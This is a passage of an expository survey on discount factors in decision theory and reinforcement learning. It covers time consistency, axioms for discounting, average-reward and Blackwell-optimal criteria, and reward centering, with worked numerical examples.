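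Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, found technical faults in the original analysis, including that it unintentionally implied an upper limit on utility. They give corrected conditions that hold exactly when an agent ranks programs by a discounted sum with a constant γ between 0 and 1. These still include stationarity, along with a condition they call tail robustness, which requires that a strict preference between a program and a constant one not depend on what happens in the sufficiently remote future.

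Tail robustness limits how fast rewards can grow. If a program's reward rises by 2 per cent each period, its discounted sum is finite only when the discount factor γ is below about 0.98. The sum is infinite for an agent with γ = 0.99, so the theorem doesn't cover that agent's preferences about the program.

### Plans that the agent later reverses

Stationarity compares two choices made at the same moment, but time passes between making a plan and carrying it out. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied agents whose preferences change during that time.

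Suppose an agent gives a reward that is $d$ days away the weight $1/(1+d)$. It compares a reward of 100 with a reward of 150 that arrives a day later:

| When the agent chooses | Value of 100 | Value of 150, one day later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the smaller reward | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| 1 day before | 50 | 50 |
| On the day of the smaller reward | 100 | 75 |

A month ahead, the agent plans to wait for the reward of 150, but on the day it takes the 100, even though it has learned nothing new and the rewards are the same. Lattimore and Hutter cite an experiment in which many people made a similar switch, preferring 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but 100 dollars today to 110 dollars tomorrow.

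An agent that foresees its own reversal has a reason to prevent it. At the start, the later reward is worth about 1.5 more to it than the earlier one, so it should be willing to give up almost that much to commit itself to waiting. If it can't commit itself, Strotz advises choosing the best plan among those it will actually carry out.

Strotz proved that, if weights depend on delay alone, only geometric discounting, with a constant γ, avoids such reversals. For given amounts, an agent's choice between a reward and a larger one a day later depends only on the ratio between the two weights. If that ratio changes as the day approaches, the agent's choice also changes for some amounts. The ratio must therefore be the same at every delay, and that constant ratio is γ. The agent in the table always waits if γ = 0.9, because 135 is more than 100, and never waits if γ = 0.5.

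### Weights that depend on the agent's age

Strotz's result assumes that an agent discounts in the same way throughout its life. Lattimore and Hutter drop this assumption. They write $d^k_t$ for the weight that an agent of age $k$ gives to a reward at time $t$, and prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if

$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\qquad\text{for all } t\ge k$$

where $\alpha_k$ may be different at each age. As the agent gets older, it may multiply all its remaining weights by the same number, which doesn't affect any choice, but it can't change their proportions.

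This permits far more than a constant γ. The curve in the table becomes time-consistent if the agent attaches it to dates instead of delays, like the agent whose horizon keeps growing. The agent then becomes more patient over time without ever reversing its plans. Suppose a reward on day $t$ has the weight $1/(1+t)$, whatever today's date is. On day 0 the agent still prefers 100 at once to 150 a day later, but it also prefers 150 on day 31 to 100 on day 30. When day 30 comes, the weighted values are still 4.7 for the 150 and 3.2 for the 100, so it waits.

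An agent that knows it will live for 1,000 steps can also give each of those steps a weight of 1 and everything afterwards a weight of 0. It is then time-consistent and doesn't discount within its lifetime. If it instead always looks 1,000 steps ahead, it may keep changing its plans, because each new plan includes a step that the previous one ignored.

Lattimore and Hutter give an extreme example, in which an agent counts only rewards at the present step and the next one. It can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third, approaching 1. At every step the agent prefers to collect at the next one, so it waits for ever and gets nothing. An agent that discounts by a factor of γ = 0.9 per step values the first four options at 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583, so it waits until the third step and collects 3/4.

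The short-sighted agent can do better if it understands its own inconsistency and treats its future selves as other players in a game. Suppose each self expects later selves to collect only at even steps. At step 1 the agent waits because it expects to collect at step 2. At step 2 it collects because the next chance is at step 4, which is too far away for it to value. But collecting only at odd steps is equally stable, and then the agent takes a reward of 1/2 at step 1. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a stable plan always exists under their assumptions, but there may be several with different rewards.

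Small departures from consistency do less harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent's loss, judged by its initial preferences, is at most the sum of the changes in its weights from one step to the next, plus an arbitrarily small margin. Rounding errors in a stored value of γ therefore can't cause serious reversals.

Not everyone regards time inconsistency as a defect. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that an agent that really looks ahead should care about its overall wellbeing in all future periods, including the pleasure or dread it will then feel about its own future. They conclude that such an agent is necessarily time-inconsistent.

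For example, suppose an agent's wellbeing today is today's pleasure, plus 0.5 times its wellbeing tomorrow, plus 0.2 times its wellbeing the day after. Pleasure tomorrow then has a weight of 0.5, and pleasure the day after has a weight of 0.45, with 0.25 coming through tomorrow's wellbeing and 0.2 directly. The agent takes 100 today over 150 tomorrow, which is worth 75 today. But it plans to choose 150 the day after tomorrow, worth 67.5, over 100 tomorrow, worth 50. When tomorrow comes, it will reverse that choice and take the 100. If the agent gave no direct weight to its wellbeing two days ahead, the weights would be geometric and the reversal would disappear. An agent might therefore have a reason to reject time consistency, although it will then abandon some of its plans.

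### Discount factors above 1

Koopmans's programs have no chance events and no decisions after the first. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, starts instead from "prospects", each of which is a starting state together with a policy for acting from then on. The agent ranks prospects and lotteries over them, and its preferences obey seven axioms:

1. Asymmetry. If the agent prefers $p$ to $q$, it doesn't prefer $q$ to $p$.
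2. Negative transitivity. If it prefers neither $p$ to $q$ nor $q$ to $r$, it doesn't prefer $p$ to $r$.
3. Independence. If it prefers $p$ to $q$, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting $r$ instead.
4. Continuity. If it prefers $p$ to $q$ and $q$ to $r$, some gamble between $p$ and $r$ is better than $q$ and another is worse.
5. Irrelevance of unrealizable actions. Two policies that lead to the same process from a given state are equally good there.
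6. Dynamic consistency. The agent ranks ways of continuing after an action in the same order before and after it takes the action.
7. Horizon continuity. If the agent follows one policy for $n$ steps and then switches to another, the value of doing so approaches the value of never switching as $n$ grows.

The first four axioms are standard in decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences over gambles obey axioms of this kind acts as if it assigned each outcome a number, called a utility, and chose the gamble with the highest average utility. The agent's preferences determine these utilities except for the choice of zero point and unit, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ.

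Dynamic consistency adds the link between one step and the next. Before taking action $a$ in state $s$, the agent has a utility for each policy $\Pi$ that could follow. After taking the action, but before seeing its result, it has another. The two sets of numbers describe the same preferences, so they can differ only in zero point and unit:

$$U(s,a\Pi)=R(s,a)+\Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[U(s',\Pi)\bigr]$$

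where $s'$ is the next state. $R$, the shift in the zero point, acts as the reward. Γ, the change of unit, acts as the discount factor. It has to be positive, since a negative number would reverse the ranking, but the first six axioms do not make it constant or keep it below 1.

Pitis illustrates why a constant γ may be too restrictive with someone who walks along a cliff for ever. There are three parallel paths. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up, and assigns these utilities:

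| Walk | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low path for ever | 100 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 |
| High path for ever | 50 |
| Middle, jumping to low at once | 80 |
| Middle for one step, then jumping to low | 70 |
| High, jumping to middle and then low at once | 70 |
| High for one step, then jumping down twice | 60 |

A constant γ can fit the first three values alone. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 10, 0 and 5 per step produce 100, 0 and 50. But it cannot also fit the walks that combine paths. A step on the middle path followed by a walk worth 80 is worth 70, so under a constant γ the reward for that step must be $70-80\gamma$. A step on the high path followed by a walk worth 70 is worth 60, so its reward must be $60-70\gamma$. The middle step's reward is therefore higher by $10-10\gamma$ for any γ below 1. Staying on the middle path forever should then be better than staying on the high path, but the walker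 values the middle path at 0 and the high path at 50.

A variable Γ solves the problem. Suppose a step along the high path has a reward of 25 and Γ = 0.5, and a step along the middle path has a reward of 0 and Γ = 0.875. The mixed walks then have values of 60 and 70, and walking forever has a value of 50 on the high path and 0 on the middle path, as required. Another solution is to keep γ constant and let each reward depend on the whole route so far, but the walker would then have to remember the route.

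Γ can even be greater than 1. Pitis changes the example so that a walker trying to stay on the high path slips to the middle half the time, and raises Γ for that step to 1.2. If the walker continues from the middle with the walk worth 80, the value $X$ of trying to stay high satisfies

$$X=25+1.2\,(0.5X+0.5\times 80)$$

which gives $X$ = 182.5. The value is finite because the chance of still being on the high path shrinks faster than the factor of 1.2 can build up.

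Without the slip, a switch of plan after $n$ steps on the high path would have $1.2^n$ times the effect of the same switch now. For a switch 100 steps ahead, that is about 80 million times. Horizon continuity rules this out because it requires the effect of a switch to shrink to zero as the delay grows. It is the only one of the seven axioms that requires discounting, and it does so only in the long run.

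Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein had earlier derived nearly the same formula with Γ never above 1. They assumed that an agent can value any sequence of events and that these values have limits. If some step had Γ = 1.2, repeatedly putting it in front of a valuable sequence would push the value past any limit. Pitis replies that some sequences can't happen. For example, a chess program doesn't need to value a game in which White plays the same pawn move forever. This reply seems fair for an agent in a known environment, but an agent that might meet any environment, as AIXI might, can ignore fewer sequences.

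Pitis also proves that for any γ of at least 0 and less than 1, exactly one set of rewards reproduces the value of acting optimally. Even γ = 0 works on the original cliff if the walker gets 100 for a step on the low path, 80 for jumping and 70 for staying on the middle path, and 70 for jumping and 60 for staying on the high path. A walker that maximises only the next reward then jumps down at every chance, as the far-sighted walker does, because each reward already includes the value of everything that follows.

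An observer who sees only optimal behaviour therefore cannot tell what γ an optimiser uses, or whether it discounts at all, without separate knowledge of its rewards. Different combinations of γ and rewards can still rank suboptimal policies differently. With γ = 0 and these rewards, the agent ranks staying on the middle path above staying on the high one, the reverse of the walker's real preference. Pitis considers this potentially serious because real agents may never find the optimal policy and have to choose among inferior ones.

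### A sum of rewards without discounting

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences it fits. They rank finite histories of observations and actions, and gambles between them. Their first four axioms are the standard ones for gambles. The fifth, "temporal γ-indifference", is new:

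$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,A$$

Here $t$ is a single step, $t\cdot A$ is the history $A$ with that step put in front, ∼ means the agent is indifferent, and the fractions are probabilities.

Suppose history $A$ is worth 10, history $B$ is worth 2, and $t$ is a step of waiting with no reward. If γ = 0.5, each gamble gives the delayed history probability 2/3 and the other 1/3. The first gamble delays $A$ and is worth an average of 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 2 = 4. The second delays $B$ and is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 10 = 4. If γ = 1, both gambles are worth 6 with equal probabilities, so the agent doesn't mind which history is delayed.

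Bowling and colleagues prove that an agent's preferences obey the five axioms if and only if each step can be assigned a reward and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 such that the agent ranks histories by their discounted sum of rewards. Because γ can equal 1, an agent that is rational in their sense needn't discount.

Two further theorems show what determines γ. If an agent satisfies the four standard axioms and its ranking of two continuations never depends on whether a given step comes before them, its γ can be any number from 0 upwards, including numbers above 1. If the agent also satisfies additivity, a stronger condition under which the earlier step doesn't change the size of the stakes in a gamble either, γ must be exactly 1 everywhere. Discounting is therefore the case where a delay changes how much is at stake without changing which option is better.

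Koopmans needed γ below 1 so that an endless program would have a finite value. Bowling and colleagues assign values only to finite histories. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its expected total reward is never lower than the other's. This rule works with γ = 1, even when both totals grow for ever, and it covers some agents that maximise average reward.

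Comparing undiscounted running totals leaves some pairs of policies unranked. Suppose one policy earns 1, 0, 0, 1 and another earns 0, 1, 1, 0, with each pattern repeated forever. The first is ahead by 1 after one step, level after two, behind by 1 after three and level again after four. This cycle repeats, so neither policy stays ahead permanently. Any discount factor γ below 1, however close to 1, ranks the first policy higher, because its reward in the first step outweighs the later differences.

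### Equal weight for every period

In 1928, Frank Ramsey called it ethically indefensible to discount later enjoyments relative to earlier ones. His objection is strongest when different people live in the earlier and later periods. At γ = 0.99 per year, a harm of one million units in 2,000 years counts for less than 0.002 of a unit today, even though the people harmed would suffer just as much as if it happened now.

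An agent that follows Ramsey in treating all periods equally over an infinite future has to give up another condition. The standard reference is the economist Peter Diamond's 1965 work, which, as Fonseca notes, reworked Koopmans's analysis without stationarity. Three conditions conflict. Equal treatment means that swapping the rewards of two periods makes no difference. Sensitivity means that an extra reward in any one period is an improvement. Continuity means that if programs agree with a given program for longer and longer, their values approach its value.

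Take a program with a reward of 1 in the first period and 0 in every later period. By equal treatment, moving the 1 to period 10, or to period one million, leaves the program's value unchanged. But the later the 1 comes, the longer the program matches one with no reward at all, so by continuity its value must approach the value of that program. Since moving the 1 doesn't change the value, the two values must be equal. The reward of 1 is then no improvement, which contradicts sensitivity.

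This form of continuity is close to Pitis's horizon continuity. A follower of Ramsey could reasonably reject it, because it already makes events negligible if they are far enough away. Without it, the agent is left with the rule that prefers whichever option's total is eventually ahead, which leaves some pairs unranked. An agent that gives up sensitivity instead can ignore any finite number of periods, as an agent that maximises average reward does.

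Fonseca describes a moral problem with weighting all periods equally. If there are infinitely many periods, a planner could justify starving the first generation for a tiny but permanent improvement in everyone else's life. An improvement of 0.01 per period makes up for a loss of 1,000 after 100,000 periods, and every period after that adds a net gain. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the same improvement justifies a sacrifice of at most 0.99. Fonseca concludes that we can either count every generation equally, in which case no single one matters, or make each one matter but count some for less.

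The conflict between Ramsey and Koopmans arises only if the future is infinite. Over any finite number of periods, a plain sum of rewards treats every period equally, responds to each reward and is continuous. A planner who maximises that sum can still require large sacrifices from the first generation.

The case for a positive discount rate over infinite time depends on there being a first period. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* records a reply to Koopmans in which a participant let time run infinitely in both directions and found that only a zero discount rate allowed any maximisation. With γ below 1, the weights on rewards grow without limit going back into the past. This matters little for an agent that learns by acting, because it can't choose its past rewards.

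### Preferences that break the axioms

These axioms are conditions on a ranking, so the theorem applies to any optimiser whose ranking satisfies them, whether it is made of neurons, chips or anything else. Bowling and colleagues extend their result to cases where the ranking belongs to a designer, such as a programmer, who sends rewards to a separate agent. The designer's preferences then determine γ.

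The value of γ depends on the length of a step. An agent with γ = 0.99 per second has γ of about 0.55 per minute, so two devices that decide at different speeds can have different values of γ but the same patience.

An optimiser can also break the axioms while pursuing a clear goal. For example, a self-driving taxi might have to earn as much as possible while keeping its chance of a crash at or below 1 per cent. One route earns 5 with no risk, and another earns 10 with a 2 per cent risk, so it takes the safe one. If a coin toss first decides whether the taxi goes out at all, the risky route has an overall crash chance of 1 per cent and earns 5 on average, while the safe one earns 2.5, so the taxi plans to take the risky route. The coin toss has reversed its preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with this kind of limit can also violate continuity.

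Their own axiom fails for some agents that dislike variation. Suppose chance first gives an agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it picks whichever reward makes the total 1, so its best choice depends on the first reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward based only on the agent's latest experience. In one of their examples, an agent must take different actions in two situations, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which situation.

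Such agents can still treat their goals as a sum of rewards if they obey the four standard axioms for gambles. The reward for each step is then the change it makes to the utility of the whole history, with no discounting. But to calculate this reward, an agent may need to remember everything that has happened to it, and a physical agent with limited memory may not be able to.

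## Reinforcement learning without a discount factor

An agent can be rational without discounting, yet most reinforcement-learning programs use a discount factor, γ, below 1. In some, γ describes something real, such as an investor's preference for early payment or the chance that a robot will break down. In others, the designer cares equally about every reward and uses γ only because it makes the calculation work. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) call this second kind of discount factor "artificial" in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*.

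### What γ does for the calculation

As in Koopmans's theory, discounting gives an endless future a finite value. Without discounting, a program that earns 2 units per step forever and one that earns 3 both have infinite totals, but at γ = 0.9 their totals are 20 and 30.

Discounting also helps a program calculate values. A common method starts with a guess at the value of each state and repeats the Bellman update. The update replaces each state's value with the highest total that any available action gives, where the total is the immediate reward plus γ times the current value of the next state. If two programs start from different guesses, each round of updates multiplies the largest difference between them by γ or less. When γ is below 1, the update is therefore a contraction, which guarantees that every starting guess leads to the same answer. At γ = 0.9, an initial error of 100 is at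 most 35 after ten rounds and 0.003 after a hundred. At γ = 1 the guarantee disappears. If a state gives a reward of 2 and leads back to itself, its value rises by 2 in every round, without limit.

Designers often choose an artificial γ by trial and error. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs with different discount factors to collect rewards on a grid, and scored them on undiscounted reward. Effective horizons of 16 and 32 steps worked best for gathering 40 scattered items. In another task, where a large reward disappeared after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps. Every program had the same goal of collecting as much reward as possible, and γ affected how well it learned to do this. Some designers also lower γ when data are scarce.

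### A choice that depends on γ

An agent at a fork has two options. Option A pays 2 and brings the agent back to the fork after one step. Option B is a loop of five steps that pays 15 at the last step and nothing before. If the agent always makes the same choice, its discounted totals from the fork are

$$V_A=\frac{2}{1-\gamma},\qquad V_B=\frac{15\,\gamma^4}{1-\gamma^5}$$

At γ = 0.5, A is worth 4 and B is worth 0.97. At γ = 0.9, A is worth 20 and B is worth 24. B becomes worth more than A near γ = 0.83.

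An agent with γ = 0.5 is right to choose A if γ is its real preference, but wrong if γ is only a setting, because A earns 10 in the time that B earns 15.

An artificial γ can stop an agent from reaching its goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that starts at position 0 on a line and has to reach position 5, where its costs end. A move from position $x$ costs $x+1$, so the trip costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The robot can also push against the end of the line at 0, which costs 1 per step and leaves it at 0.

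Without discounting, the total penalty for staying at 0 is infinite, so the robot should make the trip. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is 10 for staying and 11.4 for the trip, because discounting mostly shrinks the penalties of later steps. A robot that minimises its discounted penalty therefore stays at 0 for ever, as it does for any γ below about 0.916.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that engineers should minimise the true cost, such as energy or money. But their robot fails only by that standard. If each step really carried a one-in-ten chance that somebody would cancel the job, staying at 0 would cost less on average than setting out.

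### Total reward and average reward

The simplest objective without γ is total reward over a fixed number of steps. But the best action may then depend on how much time remains. An agent at the fork with five steps left should choose B, for a total reward of 15 instead of 10, but with four steps left it should choose A, because B would give no reward before the end. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of a basketball player, who should try a shot from beyond the halfway line only in the final seconds.

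Many tasks have no natural last step, such as routing internet packets or controlling the temperature of a data centre. For these, researchers can use the average reward per step of a policy π,

$$r(\pi)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t\Bigr]$$

By the average-reward criterion, an option with an average reward of 3 is better than one with an average reward of 2. Discounting makes the starting conditions matter, while the average depends on long-run behaviour (*Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, 2026).

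Replacing discounted cost with average cost doesn't always get the robot on the line to its goal. Suppose somebody returns it to position 0 after each arrival. Each round then costs 15 over six steps, counting the return as one step, or 2.5 per step, while staying at 0 costs 1 per step. The robot therefore stays at 0 unless each arrival earns a bonus of more than 9. Georgiev and colleagues show that such a bonus must in general be chosen carefully, because changing its size can make a different route to the goal look best.

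### Why γ can drop out of the ranking

If we average each policy's discounted value over all the states that the policy visits, γ does not affect which policy is best, even though the fork example suggests that it must.

Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the long-run share of time that policy π spends in state $s$, $r_\pi(s)$ its expected reward there, and $v_\pi(s)$ its discounted value from there. That value is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state:

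$$v_\pi(s)=r_\pi(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s'\mid s)\,v_\pi(s')$$

Now take the average of both sides, weighting each state by $d_\pi(s)$. The average of the immediate rewards is $r(\pi)$. If we pick a state at random according to these shares and let the policy take one step, the next state has the same distribution, because the shares describe the long run. The average value of the next state is therefore the same as the average value of the current one. Calling that average $J$, we get $J=r(\pi)+\gamma J$, and so

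$$J=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,v_\pi(s)=\frac{r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the same for every policy, so a policy with a higher average reward has a higher $J$ at every γ. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto prove this in their reinforcement learning textbook. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) builds on this proof.

In the fork example with γ = 0.5, the five positions on the B loop have values of 0.97, 1.94, 3.87, 7.74 and 15.48, rising as the payment gets closer. Their average is 6, which is 3/(1−0.5). Option A has one position, worth 4.

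| γ | A, from the fork | B, from the fork | A, average over its states | B, average over its states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.97 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 24 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 294 | 200 | 300 |

The identity holds only if each policy stays fixed over time and we weight its values by the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. If we instead take every value from the fork, which is the worst position on the B loop, γ matters again. The identity also holds for other discount functions whose weights depend only on delay and have a finite sum, which replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$. It doesn't cover the hyperbolic weights $1/(1+d)$, because their sum is infinite.

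Despite the identity, a program's γ can affect whether it finds the policy with the best average reward. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the discounted value of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate in the current state. At the fork, with γ = 0.5, it would learn to choose A. In the lecture *Demystifying Discounting* (2024), Naik explains the difference by separating the problem, which doesn't include γ, from the methods of solving it, some of which γ affects.

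Naik and colleagues mainly argue that when an agent can't represent every policy, it may have no best policy under the usual definition, which requires the best policy to be best in every state. Suppose a robot can't tell a kitchen from a hall, so it has to turn the same way in both. Turning left has a discounted value of 10 in the kitchen and 4 in the hall, and turning right has 5 and 8. Neither policy is better in both rooms, so neither meets the definition. An agent with separate memory for each room avoids this problem by turning left in the kitchen and right in the hall.

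The choice between the two policies depends on how much each room counts. If the rooms count in proportion to the time each policy spends in them, the identity applies and γ doesn't affect the choice. If only the starting room counts, the discounted problem has a definite answer. Naik and colleagues reject this option because an agent with a long life may never see its starting state again. This objection holds for a data centre's controller, but not for an agent that really cares more about the next few steps than about later ones.

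### What a step costs without γ

An agent that maximises average reward still has to weigh time against reward, because each step it spends on one thing is a step it can't spend on another. If the best available policy earns $\bar r$ per step, an action that brings a reward of $R$ and takes τ steps is worth

$$R-\tau\,\bar r$$

At the fork, the average reward per step, $\bar r$, is 3. Option A gives a reward of 2 in one step, which is 1 less than the average. Option B gives 15 in five steps, which matches the average, as the best option always does.

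This cost also determines when a forager should leave a patch. Suppose a bird gets 10, 8, 6, 3 and then 1 unit of food in successive minutes, and flying to a fresh patch takes three minutes. If it leaves after the third minute, it gets 24 units every six minutes. That average of 4 per minute is the best it can do, because the fourth minute would bring only 3. If the flight takes ten minutes, the best average falls to 1.9, so the bird should stay for the fourth minute. Under the general rule, called the marginal value theorem, a forager should leave when the patch's rate of return falls to the average for the environment. According to *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*, researchers have found behaviour that fits this rule in humans, monkeys, seals and plants.

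The reward forgone as time passes also affects how fast an animal should act. Suppose that pressing a lever in τ seconds takes 4/τ units of effort, so acting faster takes more effort. The animal also forgoes the average reward $\bar r$ each second, so its total loss is $4/\tau+\tau\bar r$, which is lowest at $\tau=2/\sqrt{\bar r}$. It should take two seconds if the average reward is 1 per second, and one second if it is 4. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* sets out the same reasoning for animals that choose how quickly to act, and *Thorndike's Law 2.0* calls the reward forgone through inactivity the "cost of sloth".

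A patient agent can therefore behave as if it were in a hurry, because it has something better to do with the time.

Some optimisers don't face even this trade-off. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for finishing a single job and has no deadline and nothing else to do. Its total reward is 1 whether it finishes at step 10 or step 10,000, and its long-run average reward is 0 either way. Without γ, taking longer reduces the agent's reward only if it has a deadline or another use for its time.

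### Rewards that the average ignores

The robot with a single job also shows a weakness of average reward, which is the same whether the robot finishes the job or never does. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) write in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that the average "ignores any return gathered in finite time". A policy that earns nothing for a million steps and then 3 per step for ever has the same average as one that earns 3 per step from the start.

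Researchers break such ties with a second criterion, bias, which measures how far a policy's running total of reward is, on average, above or below that of a steady stream at the policy's average rate. Suppose option A gives a reward of 3 per step instead of 2, so that both options average 3. A's running total then exceeds B's by 3, 6, 9, 12 and 0 in a repeating cycle. The mean lead is 6, so A's bias is higher by 6. A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among the policies with the best average reward, so the agent should now choose A.

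David Blackwell's work of 1962 connects these criteria to discounting. For a policy π starting in state $s$,

$$v_\pi(s)=\frac{r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}+b_\pi(s)+e_\pi(s)$$

where $b_\pi(s)$ is the bias and $e_\pi(s)$ is an error that shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Under the original payments, B's average is 3 and its bias at the fork is −6. At γ = 0.99, this gives 300 − 6 = 294, as in the table. When γ is very close to 1, the first term is so large that any difference in average reward decides the ranking. If the averages are equal, the bias decides.

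If the biases are equal too, two policies can still differ in the error term. Suppose one policy earns 2 and stops, while another earns 1, then 1 again, and stops. Both have an average reward of 0 and a bias of 2. The first has a discounted value of 2 and the second $1+\gamma$, so the first is better for every γ below 1.

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is best for every γ close enough to 1, and this criterion settles all these ties. Blackwell proved that every finite MDP has such a policy. For any fixed policy, the discounted value of a state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values at a state is also such a ratio, so it changes sign only finitely many times. Only finitely many policies assign one action to each state, so above some γ less than 1 none of these differences changes sign and the ranking stays the same.

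Below that point, the best policy may change several times. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains that the range of γ from 0 to 1 splits into a finite number of segments, each with its own best policy. In an example from Samiei and colleagues, one branch gives a reward of 10 at once, and the other gives 0, then 50, then −50. The second branch has a discounted value of $50\gamma-50\gamma^2$, which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. The first branch is therefore best both when γ is near 1, which makes it Blackwell-optimal, and when γ is near 0, which describes a very impatient agent.

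Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use Blackwell's idea to shorten the written reasoning of language models. Each token, a word or part of one, counts as a step, and the model gets a reward of 1 at the end if its answer is correct. Setting γ just below 1, instead of at 1, makes a correct answer worth more when it takes fewer tokens. They prove that, for any finite set of policies, if γ is close enough to 1, the policies with the highest expected discounted reward are the most accurate ones and, among those, the ones that reach correct answers in the fewest steps on average.

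If the discount factor γ is too low, training favours shorter answers even when they are less accurate. When γ is below about 0.9976, a 50-token answer that is right 80 per cent of the time has a higher expected discounted reward than a 100-token answer that is right 90 per cent of the time. In tests on mathematics problems, Ayoub and colleagues report that training with discounting produced much shorter answers than training without it, with the same accuracy.

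Bias and Blackwell optimality answer only part of the objection to average reward, because under both criteria finite amounts of reward matter only when the averages are equal. Suppose the agent at the fork can get a one-time reward of a million units by agreeing to choose A for ever, at the original 2 per step. B is still optimal under both criteria, because it yields 1 more per step and catches up after about a million steps. But an agent that will last only 10,000 steps should maximise its total reward over those steps, which means choosing A.

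### Learning with γ close to 1

Blackwell's theorem suggests that ordinary discounted methods can maximise average reward if γ is set high enough. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every policy that is optimal for its γ is also Blackwell-optimal. They prove that this threshold is below 1 in any finite MDP, and give a formula for a high enough γ when the rewards and probabilities are rational.

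The safe value can be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites problems involving chance in which the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, must be on the order of $2^{n/3}$ for $n$ states, or about a million steps for 60 states. If transitions are deterministic and the agent wants only the best average reward, a horizon of $8Wn^3$ is always enough, where rewards are whole numbers and $W$ is the largest. For the fork, with five states and a largest reward of 15, this gives 15,000 steps, although about six are enough. The paper improves several of these bounds, but a learner that doesn't know its environment can't calculate its own threshold.

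A high γ also makes learning harder. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates one reason with a loop of three states. The agent earns 3 when it leaves the first state and nothing elsewhere, so its average reward is 1 per step.

| γ | Discounted values of the three states | The same values minus 1/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
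| 0.99 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

At γ = 0.99, a learner has to estimate values of about 100, but its choices depend only on differences of 1 or 2 between them. A small percentage error in the estimates can hide those differences. Reward centering removes the part the values share by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward. In a queue-management task, Q-learning with centering did not perform worse as γ approached 1. Centering also protects the learner if someone adds a constant $c$ to every reward, which would otherwise raise every value by $c/(1-\gamma)$.

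However, the learner needs a good estimate of the average. A running average of past rewards describes the policy that collected them, which may not be the one the learner is evaluating. In one test, the policy under evaluation earned 0.25 per step, but the estimate rose to about 0.5 because the learner was following a different policy. Naik and colleagues corrected this by using the learner's prediction errors to adjust the estimate.

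Other methods drop γ altogether. R-learning, which Anton Schwartz introduced in 1993, measures each reward by how far it exceeds the current estimate of the average (*A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, 2026). Without γ, however, the update for evaluating a policy is no longer a contraction under any measure of distance (*Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning*, 2026). Proofs that such methods work therefore need extra assumptions or give weaker guarantees, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists many of the basic statistical questions as open. If the agent already knows its environment, though, linear programming can efficiently find a policy with the best average reward.

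## Models that derive discounting from risk, growth and physics

A designer may set the discount factor γ below 1 only to make a calculation work, but discounting can also follow from an agent's situation. Economists and biologists have built models of this that don't assume any preference for the present. For example, an agent that values early and late rewards equally can still have a good reason to act as if it discounted, because it may not be there to collect the later ones.

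### A constant risk of loss

Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird that waits beside a bush for the raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may arrive first and eat them all. If there is a constant chance $h$ of this each day, the berries are still there after $t$ days with probability $(1-h)^t$. For an agent that faces such a risk at every step and simply adds up its rewards, the expected total is

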